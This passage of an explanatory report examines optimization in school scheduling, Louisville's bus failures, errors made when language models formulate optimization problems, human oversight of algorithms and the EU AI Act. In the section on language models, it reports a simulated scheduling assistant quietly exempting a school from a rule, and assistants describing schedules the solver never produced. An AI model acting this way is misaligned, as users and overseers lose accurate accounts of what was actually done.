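The civil rights groups also argued that the same change of timetable would be harder on parents of colour, who more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. The analysis measured who got which start time, but not how well each family could cope with it.

On December 22, the district scrapped the plan for the following year. The superintendent admitted that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, 2017). Bertsimas and colleagues describe the plan as delayed while the district adjusted the weights and constraints, but Boston soon abandoned it. The city kept the new bus routes.

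### What the Boston objective left out

None of the district's four aims took into account how far a school's start time moved from the existing one. Adding that would not have been difficult. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), for example, makes a school's loss proportional to how many minutes its start time changes. But the sum of those losses would be the same whether one school moved by two hours or four schools each moved by half an hour. A cap on each school's change better protects families from extreme changes. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, called for a maximum of one hour.

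The designers could have included such limits. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes meeting them after he had publicly criticized the plan. They knew from surveys that some families at every school would dislike any change, but the scale of the protest surprised them. Ito came to think that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its aims. He noted that nearly everyone in a photograph of the protest was white, while about 15% of families in the school system were white. That is a reason to question how representative the protesters were, but the NAACP also opposed the plan.

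The district had a tradeoff curve that compared the number of buses with a score for how well the timetable matched people's preferred times. Each extra point on the score could require dozens more buses. The curve helped show why the city couldn't give everyone their favourite time. But the score didn't measure how disruptive it would be for a school to change its times, and the survey behind it had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

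In The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman suggests that families should have been able to experiment with the model before the decision. They might then have chosen more stability, though she thinks this would have meant less equity. She also proposes a tool that would show how changing one school's time affects everyone else, so that a family could contest a result. With such a tool, the district would at least have had to discuss particular schools before it voted. Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however well the district explained it.

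### San Francisco's interactive method

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own start times. A new California law required middle schools to open no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district had until the summer of 2022 to comply.

Lian, in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem. Only officials know what matters to a district, but they need researchers to search the possible timetables. Officials usually state their aims, wait for a timetable, notice something wrong and ask again. Interactive optimization lets them explore the possible timetables themselves.

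Delarue, Lian and Martin first simplified the estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from about 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They then generated a few thousand varied, near-optimal timetables and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose conditions and see the best timetables that remained. An official who noticed an unacceptable time for one school could rule it out and immediately see how much worse the best remaining timetable was. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the researchers wanted options that were "good enough" and would not ruin the bus budget.

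They also built a simple mathematical model of how two teams with different expertise work together. In that model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. They conclude that districts should invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms. In practice, interactive tools also depend on fast algorithms, since officials could hardly have explored the options if every request had taken half an hour.

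Like other ways of browsing a shortlist, this approach limits officials to the timetables that the program generated using the approximate costs. If none of them meets the officials' conditions, a suitable one may still exist among the more than a septillion possibilities.

The district had its new start times by April 2021, and they took effect that August. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes this as the first optimization-driven change of school start times in the United States. The new schedule covered all 133 schools and saved over $5 million a year. The district had forecast savings of about $3 million in its May announcement (SFUSD 2021). Schools were to open at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30 instead of at 19 different times, though three did not move to 9:30 until 2022. Many neighbouring elementary schools also got the same finishing time, so that their teachers could train together.

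### What the survey found

In spring 2022, the district surveyed parents and staff. The published paper puts the survey's size at about 27,000 people, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes. But *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster from Georgia Tech on the same survey, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. So 27,000 is probably the number of people the district invited, in which case fewer than a quarter replied.

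The average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It depended mainly on whether people got the time they wanted:

| Start time at the respondent's school | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

These averages imply that between two-fifths and two-thirds of respondents got their first choice. Satisfaction also varied by race, from 2.90 among American Indian and 2.98 among African American respondents to 3.41 among Asian and 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents. Each minute that a school's start time moved later was associated with a 0.031-point drop in satisfaction. If that effect is constant, a 50-minute delay would lower satisfaction by about 1.5 points.

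SFUSD (2022) sent the survey only to families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools, which left out high school families, whose children the law was meant to help. Participation was voluntary, and response rates ranged from under 10% to almost 50% across schools. Adjusting the results to match the district's population changed the average by 0.04 at most, but the adjustment can't correct for satisfied and dissatisfied people in the same group responding at different rates.

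The survey is good evidence that the new times did not provoke a backlash like Boston's, but weak evidence for the interactive method, because it had no comparison with a timetable that officials had chosen another way. People who got their first choice would probably have been pleased whatever software the district had used.

### Why San Francisco's times lasted

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded from the process. Martin worked on both the Boston and San Francisco projects, so he knows them well but also has a stake in the explanation. The paper lists parents and principals among the people who used San Francisco's tools, whereas UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers. If officials were the main users, ordinary families feeling included can't explain much of the difference between the two cities.

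The two plans also asked very different things of families:

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 62% |
| Largest changes | 17 elementary schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Earliest new start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Notice before the change | About nine months | Less than five months |
| State law requiring later high school starts | No | Yes |

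The San Francisco percentage is based on the 127 schools in the district's breakdown of the changes. No San Francisco school could have moved by two hours, because all old and new start times fell between 7:40 and 9:30. Families there had less notice than those in Boston, so the short notice that angered Boston's parents was probably not decisive by itself.

The law must have helped, because it ended the argument over whether to move high schools. But it left only elementary schools eligible for the 7:50 start and didn't settle which of them would open early, the issue that caused most of the anger in Boston. The pandemic may have mattered as much. San Francisco's schools had not used their old timetables for over a year, so families had fewer existing routines to lose.

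Boston's politics were also unusually hostile. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and Wu threatened to vote against the school budget. But other districts, including Saint Paul in Minnesota, have made similar changes and kept them, according to Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*. If San Francisco's change was the first to rely on optimization, those districts made theirs without it, so interactive optimization is not necessary for a lasting change.

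Smaller losses for families seem the most likely main reason for the difference, and the law and the pandemic probably made those losses easier to accept. Interaction may also have helped by letting officials notice and reject extreme changes before any announcement. Boston's designers could have prevented such changes by capping them in the original program, but nobody told them to. The two cities differed in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

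### Louisville's three changes at once

On August 9, 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, a district of about 93,000 pupils that includes Louisville, opened with new bus routes, new start times and a new system of school choice. After the failure of that first day, the district commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. The auditors concluded that the three changes had to be examined together to understand the failure.

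The district was short of drivers and wanted the new start times and routes to reduce the number it needed, but the choice plan increased the need for buses. The plan guaranteed pupils in western Louisville the option of a school near home or one farther away. Pupils already at a school under the old boundaries could stay there, so buses would have to serve two sets of boundaries for several years. Staff gave the auditors one estimate that the choice plan alone would require 100 additional routes.

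State auditors had recommended in 2020 that the district include its transport department in discussions about school choice. Prismatic Services found no sign that the department was directly involved in setting the boundaries, or that planners regularly consulted it. Project leaders said that "no constraints" had required them to consider whether the buses could serve their plan. When a board member asked about transport funding in May 2020, the superintendent said the impact would depend on how many pupils chose local schools. Later presentations to the board did not address the question.

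The district's staff considered the choice plan long overdue because earlier rules had sent 94% of pupils of colour out of their communities to school, compared with 6% of white pupils. They also believed the board might have rejected the plan if it had forced existing pupils to move. These are good arguments for the plan, but they don't explain why nobody matched it to the number of drivers.

The district kept its usual enrolment calendar, which made route planning harder. Families could apply for transfers from May 1, and staff assigned pupils to schools daily until August 8, the day before term began. Anyone who planned routes earlier in the summer had to guess where some pupils would live, which school they would attend and whether they would take the bus.

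The district had also given up a chance to test its plan. In early 2022 it had intended to move a small number of schools to a 9:55 start that August, but it decided instead to introduce all the changes together a year later. The smaller change would have shown whether drivers could complete the new routes on time while most of the old system was still running.

The routing vendor, AlphaRoute, promoted its connections to MIT. The audit gives examples of very long routes and lists stops in the vendor's plan that the auditors considered unsafe. Columbus, Ohio, had already had trouble with AlphaRoute's software, according to Fortune (2023). The district began using the company's routes in fall 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract, but it couldn't make adjustments quickly and went back to its previous product in the middle of the year.

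After the first day, Louisville still had too few drivers and routes to honour every family's choice of school. Some parents gave up a distant school because no bus could take their child there. One employee recorded 57 transfer requests caused by a lack of transport, and the district resolved some of them by finding a bus.

### How small errors spread between schools

The efficiency of staggered start times also makes a bus system fragile, much as one withdrawal can stop a long cycle of kidney transplants. Suppose a bus makes three afternoon runs that start an hour apart and should each take 50 minutes. The last run should end 170 minutes after the first begins. If every run takes longer than planned, the delays add up:

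| Actual length of each run | Last run ends after | Delay for the last pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 170 minutes | None |
| 65 minutes | 195 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 270 minutes | 100 minutes |

A few extra stops can lengthen a bus run from 50 minutes to 65. Anyone who adds stops by hand has to recalculate the later times for all three schools the bus serves, or the printed timetable will be wrong even for families whose stops haven't changed. If the driver is absent, all three schools lose a bus.

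Bertsimas and colleagues treated driving times as fixed and known, and acknowledged that this made accidents and bad weather harder to account for. To compensate, they had buses arrive 10 to 15 minutes before school began, although unloading might take only three. Boston also kept 70 more buses than the program calculated it needed. An optimizer that counts the spare time and buses only as a financial cost will remove them unless someone adds a constraint to keep them.

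A tradeoff frontier could have revealed one of Louisville's problems, that more school choice required more drivers, if the planners had put school choice and bus routes in the same model. But it would not have shown that a run planned at 50 minutes took 90, because every plan on the frontier would have used the same wrong figure. A certificate of optimality would have been valid only for a problem with the wrong travel times. A parent could have learned from a counterfactual explanation exactly which change would schedule the bus to be home by 4:30, but no driver could have kept to that timetable.

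Drivers can find such errors by testing the tightest routes before term begins, and dispatchers can check that the optimizer used the latest enrolment list. The people who notice problems also need to feel safe reporting them. Prismatic Services' interviewees expressed more concern than usual about confidentiality, and a few feared retaliation if colleagues learned what they had told the auditors.

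## Language models that write and explain optimization models

San Francisco's officials explored school start times by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, lets people make such requests in ordinary words. It can turn a description of a problem into a formulation, meaning the variables, objective and constraints that a solver needs. It can also turn a "what if" question into a modified problem for the solver to run, and describe the results.

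The 2022 NL4OPT competition involved turning short word problems into optimization formulations, and in 2023 a system called OptiGuide answered what-if questions about supply chains. Drossman and colleagues point out that anyone can now take a decision problem to a general chatbot and get a reasonable attempt at a solution, including people who couldn't tell whether the formulation was right.

### One request, several readings

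Suppose a school district tells a language model that no child should ride the bus for longer than an hour. If *r(i)* is the scheduled ride of child *i* in minutes, the language model could write either of these constraints:

```
every child     r(i) ≤ 60                           for each child i
average         (r(1) + r(2) + ... + r(n)) / n ≤ 60
```

The district may also care about actual rides, while the program knows only the timetable. If traffic can make rides 25% longer than planned, keeping actual rides under an hour requires a scheduled limit of 48 minutes. Two tiny plans, each for three children, are enough to tell these readings apart:

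| Reading of the request | Rides of 20, 40 and 90 minutes | Rides of 20, 40 and 55 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average scheduled ride at most an hour | Allowed | Allowed |
| Every scheduled ride at most an hour | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Every actual ride at most an hour, with 25% delays | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The district might then ask how many more buses a 45-minute limit would take. The language model changes 60 to 45, the solver runs again, and the district sees the difference. If the 60-minute limit applied to the average, the 45-minute limit does too, and the answer is the number of extra buses needed to meet a limit the district never wanted.

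The language model's explanation may also fail to expose the misreading. For the first plan, the model could accurately report that rides average 50 minutes, well within the limit, without mentioning that one child rides for 90 minutes. Even if a solver certified the plan as optimal for the problem as written, the certificate would not reveal that ride either.

### How often the formulations are right

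Accuracy depends heavily on the problem. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) cites a language model that got about 85% of textbook-style problems right but only 38% of industrial ones. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a harder test, built from expert-written descriptions of 223 real industrial problems with between a thousand and a million variables. Language models trained specifically to formulate optimization problems scored between 0 and 5.5% on it. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), where the language model has to derive the problem's numbers from data, the best scores were about 0.77 out of 1, though many of the language models tested were small or old.

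*FrontierOR* (2026) gave 12 newer language models plain descriptions of 180 problems from published research and had them write complete programs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that ran on 99% of the problems. On the large instances, its programs returned a feasible plan 69% of the time, and 60% of the time that plan was no more than 1% worse than the one from the solver Gurobi. Misread problems don't account for all of the other 31%, because some programs ran out of time.

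Code that runs is therefore weak evidence that a formulation is correct. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 formulated problems that combined several requirements. A solver could solve its formulations 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% were correct.

### Silent errors

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes semantic errors, in which the code runs but solves a different problem from the one intended, from errors that stop the code or leave the solver with no feasible plan. A common repair method is to send the solver's error messages back to the language model, but according to the survey, this deals only with the 21 to 31% of failures that are pure coding errors.

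*MM-OptBench* (2026) lists typical semantic errors, such as leaving out a capacity limit, allowing fractional values for a yes-or-no decision, or using the wrong objective. *OptArgus* (2026) includes a subtler error, in which separate limits replace a combined limit. If two schools share 20 buses and the formulation lets each use up to 20, the plan could need 40.

A formulation can also be too strict, as *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains. Suppose the language model limits each bus's whole trip from the depot to an hour. No child would then ride longer than an hour, so the plan would seem to meet the request. But it might use more buses than necessary, and checking it for broken rules wouldn't reveal this.

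Drossman and colleagues found a silent error in conversations about a simplified version of San Francisco's school start times, with ten schools and three possible times. Language models played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with hidden preferences. In one conversation, the "principal" of Everett Middle School wanted pupils spread more evenly over the day. The scheduling assistant offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time, and the principal agreed. The assistant then exempted a school called McCoppin from the rule that every school must have exactly one start time.

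The new code contained a comment in plain English stating that exception. The code's readability did not protect the principal, because the principal was using the chat and not reviewing the code.

### Whether explanations match the results

A solver's raw output is a list of values such as *x(3,2)* = 1, which might mean that the third school starts at the second time. When the assistant had to interpret this list itself, it sometimes presented a schedule that the solver had not produced. The researchers fixed this with an ordinary program that converted the values into school names and times.

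They compared four versions of the assistant by how often the simulated person ended up with a schedule that suited them as well as any could:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% |
| With a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% |
| With solver output converted into a readable schedule | 54.8% |
| With four fixed operations in place of free code | 65.1% |

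The four operations were fixing or forbidding a school's start time, changing a weight, capping an objective, and removing an earlier constraint. None could drop a school from the timetable. With the newer GPT-5, the general chatbot reached 44.7% and the restricted version 63.3%, so better language models narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Conversation mattered even more. The restricted version succeeded 16.7% of the time when it had to answer a single message, and 26.3% when the simulated person tried to state every preference in that message. But the simulated people could check whether a schedule was the best possible for them, which real parents cannot do.

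These success rates measure the schedules, not the explanations. Drossman and colleagues mention earlier work that did grade explanations, but it used another language model as the judge. Some explanations are easy to check. When the restricted assistant told the principal that a 9:30 start at Everett made it impossible to keep the average change below 16 minutes, one more solver run could have confirmed it. Overseers should be more wary of a reason that no solver run supports. A formal counterfactual explanation is the result of a defined calculation, but a language model can write an equally convincing explanation without doing such a calculation.

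### San Francisco's school zones

In December 2020, San Francisco's school board approved a plan to divide the city into zones, each with several elementary schools for families to choose from. The board left the zone boundaries to be drawn later. No map could satisfy all of the district's ideal constraints, such as exact racial balance between zones, so people had to decide which ones to relax.

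Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe in *Optimization Meets Participation* how they helped the district do this. Focus groups, including parent leaders and the city's transit agency, looked at six to nine maps in sets of three and discussed what would be a deal breaker. Stakeholders' feedback led to new constraints, such as not drawing a zone across a highway or a large park. The researchers then tightened limits, such as the maximum shortage of school seats in any zone, until no map could meet them all, and asked stakeholders which to loosen. This produced 260 workable sets of limits.

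A language model later took over some of the translation. On a website, people can adjust the limits or ask for new constraints in their own words, then see the resulting map. In a talk also called *Optimization Meets Participation*, Lo reports that the district has used the approach in preliminary discussions about boundaries.

Showing residents a map is a good way to catch some misreadings. If a resident asks the program not to split a neighbourhood and the program uses the wrong boundary, the resident can see the mistake. A wrongly written limit on poverty or seat shortages is much harder to spot on a map. The paper's results compare maps and algorithms but don't measure how accurately the language model translated people's comments.

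Even correct translations can give people too much to absorb. District staff who tested a separate dashboard for comparing maps found it overwhelming, and participants could have favourite maps that hardly overlapped.

The paper also contains a mismatch between explanation and results that is unrelated to AI. It says the seven-zone plan reduced the number of high-poverty schools, but its figures show a rise from 12.4 to 13.1. Readers can catch the mistake because the paper includes the figures.

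The zones have not taken effect. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that they would not start in 2026–27 as planned. On October 13, 2026, the board voted to move instead to a neighbourhood-based system that guarantees every family a seat near home. SFUSD (2026) expects a final vote in April 2027 and a start in 2028–29.

### How practitioners check their work

Vague requests were a problem long before language models. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimization models in fields such as logistics, healthcare and education. Each described one or two real projects and diagrammed the work. The interviewees moved back and forth between six stages: defining the problem, preparing data, formulating, coding, validating and deploying.

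Customers often noticed a missing requirement only when they saw a plan that broke it. One participant said this happened "99% of the time". To check their formulations, participants mostly relied on common-sense "sniff tests", small examples and customers' reactions. Some added constraints one at a time to see whether the plan changed as expected, and one used a separate program to validate solutions. The same participant worried about non-specialists using AI to build models and "getting the wrong answer and not know it."

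The study had a small sample of 15 people, six of whom were PhD students. It describes what practitioners do but does not show which of their checks catch the most errors.

### Testing a formulation

An obvious check is to run the formulation on a case with a known answer, but this can miss many errors. Li and Hai planted errors in 326 correct formulations, and 23.8% of the 5,545 faulty versions in one analysis still gave the correct best score. For example, a missing limit on the length of bus rides makes no difference in a test district where every ride is short. In a good test case, the possible readings give different answers, as with the two plans for three children.

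Li and Hai's own tests don't require a known answer. Each test changes a number and checks whether the result changes as that number's role in the description implies. For example, raising a budget should never make the best plan worse, and setting the bus-ride limit to zero should make every plan impossible. The second test would expose a missing limit, but not a limit placed on the average ride instead of each ride, since an average of zero is impossible too. The tests raised no false alarms on the 326 correct formulations. They caught 56.1% of planted errors of the main kinds, and 40.4% of the faulty versions that gave the correct score.

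In practice, the tests are weaker. If a language model labels the numbers' roles, it can mislabel some and cause false alarms. If the list of constraints to test comes from the formulation, the tests can't detect a constraint that the language model left out, and they caught none of these omissions. When given an independent list, they caught every omission for which the conditions of the test held. The district should therefore write its own list of requirements before it sees the formulation.

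Another check is to restate the formulation in plain words. An official who reads "the average scheduled ride is at most 60 minutes" can easily notice the mistake. The survey describes an automated version, SAC-Opt, which reconstructs the meaning of a formulation to find and repair errors. It improved results on complex linear programs by 21.9%. The restatement should be based on the code alone, because a language model that has seen the original request might repeat it.

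A second language model can also review the formulation. Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge each of 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations five times and took the majority verdict. It caught 93.2% of the faulty ones but rejected 11.7% of the correct ones. The model gives no proof of its judgments, so they are better used to prompt another check than to settle whether a formulation is correct.

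The evidence for using independent second formulations is weaker, at least when the same language model writes them. Li and Hai had a small language model write eight formulations for each problem and chose the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 35.1% to 39.3% on textbook problems and from 5.7% to 6.8% on industrial ones. The gains may be small because the language model repeats the same mistake across formulations. Formulations from separate teams might do better, and disagreements between them may indicate that the request is ambiguous.

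People can check small instances by hand, as some of the practitioners did. *FrontierOR* used tiny instances to screen out bad programs before the more demanding tests. But a program can pass on a tiny instance and fail on a large one, so this check is better for finding misreadings than for predicting performance.

### AI-written heuristics

Language models also write heuristics, which search for a good plan without proving it is the best. In *FrontierOR*, older language models mostly called a solver directly, while several newer ones more often wrote their own search methods or combined the two. This can save time, but a heuristic may be harder to review because its rules can be scattered through the search code. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* found one kind of silent failure only where the language model wrote the search procedure as well as the formulation.

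*FrontierOR* also tested systems that repeatedly revise a program and keep the versions that score well. On 50 hard problems, the best system was CORAL, which some of the benchmark's creators had developed. It tried 20 programs for each problem. The share of programs that came within 1% of Gurobi's result and ran at least as fast rose from 50% to 98% on the instances used for development, and from 51% to 78% on new instances. For seven of the 50 problems, the revised program did worse on new instances than the original. An overseer should therefore withhold some test cases from the system while it revises the program.

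These were offline tests, so they don't show whether readable code would help officials oversee an AI-written scheduling rule in a real service. In the benchmark, a separate program, reviewed by experts, checked every finished plan against the problem's constraints, so nobody had to read the code. A district could do the same with a few lines of code that list every scheduled ride longer than an hour, which would include the child's 90-minute ride. This check works however the plan was made, but it can't show whether a better plan exists.

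## What human overseers must be able to see and change

Many rules require human oversight without ensuring that the overseers can provide it. A few lines of code can list every child whose scheduled bus ride is longer than an hour, but the list is useful only if somebody reads it and can get the routes changed.

### Conditions for effective oversight

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions. They need the power to affect what the system does and enough knowledge of the situation to use that power well. They also need self-control, including the ability to pay attention, and they must want to do the job properly. In practice, they need information, competence, time, authority and a reason to act.

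These conditions look different for someone reviewing one patient's result and someone reviewing the whole scheme:

| Condition | Reviewing one result | Reviewing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The patient's file, and who would lose if the result changed | The objective, the constraints, and results by group under several plans |
| Competence | Medical knowledge of the case | Medicine, ethics and some understanding of optimization |
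| Time | Enough for every case, often between a run and its announcement | Weeks or months before a rule takes effect |
| Authority | Power to stop an unsafe match | Power to change the objective or delay a launch |
| Reason to act | Concern for the patient in the file | Responsibility for people the reviewer may never meet |

Reviewing cases individually takes a lot of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarizes comments by Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, about reviewers who have many cases and little time. An official who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 school placements would need about 21 working weeks.

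Rule-level review takes far less time per person affected, but it can fail on the other conditions. Boston's School Committee had the authority to set the aims for new start times, but voted before families could see what those aims meant for each school. Louisville's transport staff knew about buses but had little say in the school choice plan. The US lung committee had information and competence when it unanimously opposed giving more weight to distance, but the board made the change anyway.

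Giving overseers a reason to act may be the hardest condition to meet. A reviewer reading H1's file can see someone to help, but the harm from overruling the optimizer falls on patients in other files. A committee sees totals instead of individual patients, and it may be reluctant to admit that its own policy has failed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making oversight work more motivating and satisfying. That could help with boredom, but it wouldn't protect someone who fears retaliation, as a few of the people the Louisville auditors interviewed did.

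### How often people override, and whether it helps

People who allocate organs in the United States sometimes depart from the computer's ranking, and this out-of-sequence allocation reached 18% of kidneys in 2023. It became more common when the government began to monitor wasted organs more closely, and less common after the government scrutinized the practice itself. The override rate therefore seems to depend on pressure on staff as well as on the quality of the ranking.

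These changes don't show whether the overrides helped. Skipping ten patients may save a kidney that all ten hospitals would have refused, or it may deprive the first patient of a kidney that their hospital would have accepted. To tell which happened, someone would have to record the reason for each override and estimate what would have happened without it. Some overrides are also just favours, as when the Chicago principal improperly admitted her own children.

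A low override rate is hard to interpret. Reviewers may agree with the computer because it is right, because they lack the time to disagree, or because they trust it too much, which is called automation bias.

When cases depend on one another, researchers studying overrides also have to count everyone affected. If they followed only H1, they would record forcing H1 into the twelve-pair plan as a success and miss the four patients who lost transplants.

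*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to the human who reviews each decision, and that human can take the blame when something goes wrong.

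Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any planned human review works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. A requirement like this might have forced the Louisville district to show that it had enough drivers before it launched the new routes.

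This is a strong reason not to treat a reviewer's signature as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to reject case-level review with a narrow purpose, such as the laboratory tests before a kidney transplant, where the reviewer has new information and clear authority to say no. Democratic approval can also become a formality, as in Boston, where the committee was unanimous but its plan lasted about two weeks.

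### When to override a single assignment

An override is easiest to justify when the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the program lacks. Suppose a clinician learns that the donor in pair 9 has developed a condition that makes surgery unsafe. The exchange {7,8,9,10} can't go ahead, whatever the optimizer recommends. But the clinician's decision leaves open what should happen to everyone else:

| Response | Exchanges carried out | Transplants |
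|---|---|---|
| Cancel the unsafe exchange | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} | 6 |
| Remove pair 9 and run the program again | {1,2,3,4}, {6,7,H2} | 7 |

The second response, running the program again, produces one more transplant, and H2 gets a kidney. But pair 5 loses a transplant it would have kept if the scheme had only cancelled the unsafe exchange. Running the program again is clearly better if nobody has received an offer yet. If pair 5 has already prepared for surgery, the scheme has to weigh its promise to them against the extra transplant.

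Overseers need different powers for correcting facts and for changing priorities. A clinician who knows that a donor's record is wrong should be able to correct it immediately. A reviewer who thinks that hard-to-match patients deserve more priority should raise this with the people who set the optimizer's objective, because applying that view only to the cases they review would treat similar patients differently.

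Sometimes there is no time to run the program again. If a bus breaks down with children on board, a dispatcher has to send the nearest spare bus and deal with the rest of the timetable later. Operators can decide in advance which changes staff may make by themselves, and record each change so that somebody can check its effects.

### Italy's teacher assignments

After software assigned thousands of teachers to posts, Italian courts had to decide what kind of human involvement the law requires. A 2015 law had created an extraordinary hiring plan, and the education ministry ran a national round of transfers in 2016. Teachers complained that the software had ignored their preferences and sent them to areas they had ranked low or not requested. In one of the resulting judgments, number 8472 of 2019, the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, described their complaint as being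 about an undisclosed algorithm that had not worked correctly.

The regional administrative court in Rome (T.A.R. Lazio) took the stricter view of automation, holding in a line of cases that software may assist officials but not replace them. In one of these cases, judgment 6606 (2019), it held that without stated reasons, neither the affected teacher nor a judge can follow how the administration reached its decision, which undermines the constitutional right to a legal defence.

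The higher court, the Consiglio di Stato, was more willing to accept automation. In judgment 2270 (2019), in a case brought by teachers against the ministry and its office in Bari, it accepted that software is suitable for large numbers of standard applications. But it required the administration to disclose the software's rule in a form people could understand, including its priorities and the data it used, and said judges had to be able to review the rule fully. It was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the court treated this as a defect serious enough to invalidate the procedure. In judgment 8472, the court added that a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it.

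Both courts objected to decisions that nobody could explain, but the regional court wanted an official to reason about each teacher, while judgment 2270 put the human judgement mainly into the rule. The second approach is more realistic for a national transfer round, because an official who gave individual reasons for one teacher's post would also have to explain why each competing teacher should not have it.

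The ministry initially refused to release the source code. After the teachers' union Gilda won access in court, four engineers examined the code for the union and its lawyer. According to Molise Tabloid, they found many anomalies and concluded that the algorithm had very probably caused the wrong assignments. They also criticized the system for using two programming languages, including the decades-old COBOL for one phase of the transfers.

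The engineers worked for one side of the dispute, and an old programming language doesn't by itself cause teachers to be assigned to the wrong province. The best test would be to run the announced rule on the original applications and compare the results with the actual assignments. This would also identify teachers who lost a post without realizing it and those who gained one through the error. The test requires the data as well as the code.

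### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that providers must enable overseers to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
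- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

The list fits programs that judge one person at a time better than it fits optimizers. An overseer who reverses one part of a kidney exchange plan also changes results for other people. Stopping the program is safe when it runs a machine that might injure someone, but in a kidney exchange it could mean that nobody gets a transplant. The duty to monitor for unexpected performance is more useful, because an overseer could meet it by comparing results between groups.

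None of the five items mentions time. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which might be read to include time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law's focus on making overseers aware of their bias. It argues that the law neglects how a system's design and the working context cause over-reliance, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce.

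Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and employment, and to August 2, 2028, for those covered by product safety laws. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

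### Does an optimizer count as AI?

The EU AI Act applies only to programs that meet its definition of an AI system, which must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are ambiguous about optimizers. They exclude programs based on classical heuristics and systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, even if those systems use machine learning. But they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and they call for each system to be assessed on its own features.

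In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the same exclusion. It argued that logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the guidelines exclude, falls within the Act's definition.

A standard solver applied to a formula that people wrote could plausibly fall outside the Act. It would be odd for the solver to count as AI if a learned shortcut that speeds it up doesn't. But the 2026 regulation creates a category for "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in its rules for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems, so lawmakers evidently expected some optimizers to count.

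The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists automated school assignment as high-risk, including systems that use siblings, capacity and home addresses to place pupils or shorten their journeys. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also list software that assigns teachers to posts using test scores, preferences and vacancies, which closely resembles the Italian case. But the Commission notes in the general part of the draft that a system must meet the definition of AI to be high-risk, and not all automated decision-making does, so the examples don't settle whether a district running deferred acceptance is covered. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

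Whether a system that assigns work is high-risk can depend on a single term in its objective. Under the draft, a scheduler that gives the best shifts to workers with high ratings is high-risk, while one that uses only availability, required qualifications or distance generally is not. A company could therefore move its scheduler into the high-risk category by adding a weight for punctuality.

Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose. In one hypothetical example, an algorithm sets drivers' pay on a ride-hailing platform. The platform has formal human oversight, but appeals rarely change anything, and the draft still treats the system as high-risk.

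### Data protection and platform work

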